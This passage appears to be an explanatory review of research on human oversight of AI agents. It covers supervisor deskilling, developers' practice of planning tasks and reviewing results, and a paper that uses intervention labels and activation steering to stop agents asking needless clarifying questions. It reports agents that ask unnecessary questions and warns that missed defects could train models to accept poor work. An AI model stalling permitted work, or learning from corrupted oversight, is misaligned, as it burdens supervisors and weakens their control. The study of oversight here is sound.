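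In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine takes over more work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same to happen to people who supervise agents. Someone who has always left a task to an agent may never learn it well enough to spot a mistake.

Careless approvals could also teach future agents that poor work is acceptable, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help people regain an overview, rotation between tasks, and regular practice of the skills that supervision requires.

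The best reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that nobody should expect a supervisor to watch an agent constantly. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, supports this view, though it was not written in response to them. The developers set limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it and reviewed the result afterwards, but did little monitoring in real time. File permissions and automatic role checks, like the one Maliha and colleagues built for working teams, do not depend on a person staying alert.

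This reply weakens the argument about attention but does not fully answer it. Advance planning can't cover a choice that nobody foresaw, such as estimating the youth price at the aquarium. Several of Magentic-UI's users also changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing partial results. A review at the end still requires attention, and by then the supervisor may know little about how the agent reached its result.

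The evidence about skill is thinner. Some of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. In the coding experiment, people who often delegated work to agents caught about as many defects as those who rarely did. But better programmers caught more, so a loss of programming skill would probably lower the catch rate. One participant in the researchers' earlier interviews said her coding skills were "getting rusty".

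Researchers would need more than a single session to settle the question. They could assign some programmers to supervise agents for several months and others to keep writing code themselves, then give both groups the same programs with hidden defects. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the supervisors should find fewer defects than the programmers who kept writing code.

### Interventions as training labels

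The mistakes a supervisor notices could help prevent later ones. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) treat each intervention as marking the moment when something went wrong inside the model. They then look for the activations behind the mistake and try to change them.

The mistake they chose was asking a needless question. An agent saw three items and a one-line request, such as to send the draft addressed to Sam, and could either act or ask for clarification. Each request appeared twice with the same wording, once when only one item fitted it and once when it was ambiguous. Four of the five models in the main experiments asked a question in more than 80% of the clear cases. The fifth, Phi-4, did so in about a third.

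Despite the paper's title, no human issued the interventions. A fixed rule with access to the right answer determined when to intervene, what kind of mistake had occurred and what the agent should have done. Human annotators who judged a sample without seeing the rule's outputs agreed with them closely. This shows that the outputs were reasonable in a very simple setting, but not that a tired person supervising real work would make the same judgements.

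The researchers used these labels to calculate a direction in each model's activations that separated asking from acting, much as the Assistant Axis separates the assistant from other characters. In new cases, shifting the activations along this direction turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions. Shifting them along random directions had almost no effect. In four of the models, the activations already represented the request as clear, so training those models to recognise ambiguity would have targeted the wrong problem.

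The researchers also measured how much work this would save a supervisor. They defined her burden as (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*, where *N* is the number of tasks, *W* the number she watches and *I* the number in which she intervenes. If she watches 50 of 100 tasks and intervenes in 40, her burden is 1.3. If she needs to watch only 20 and intervene in 5, it falls to 0.3.

One version of the method changed the activations only when a model was about to respond to a clear request with a question. This removed most of the simulated burden and preserved the useful questions. An instruction in the system prompt increased the burden. Permanent changes to the models worked less well, and the researchers' preferred method worked reliably on only one of the five models.

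The researchers could use only five of the 13 model families they screened, because many of the others either always asked or never did. The mistake was also not a departure from a role, and nobody has shown that the method would work on a customer's agent that starts to speak for the seller.

The researchers had earlier considered studying why three models often repeated a question that the user had already answered. The models stopped when the harness showed them their own previous question, so the problem disappeared before the researchers could study it. As with Paul's missing persona, the harness needed fixing, and changing the model would have been a mistake.

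The rule that supplied the labels also caught every error, which no real supervisor does. The programmers in the coding experiment missed 61% of the silent defects. If their interventions had served as labels, most of the defective programs would have entered the training data as examples of good work.
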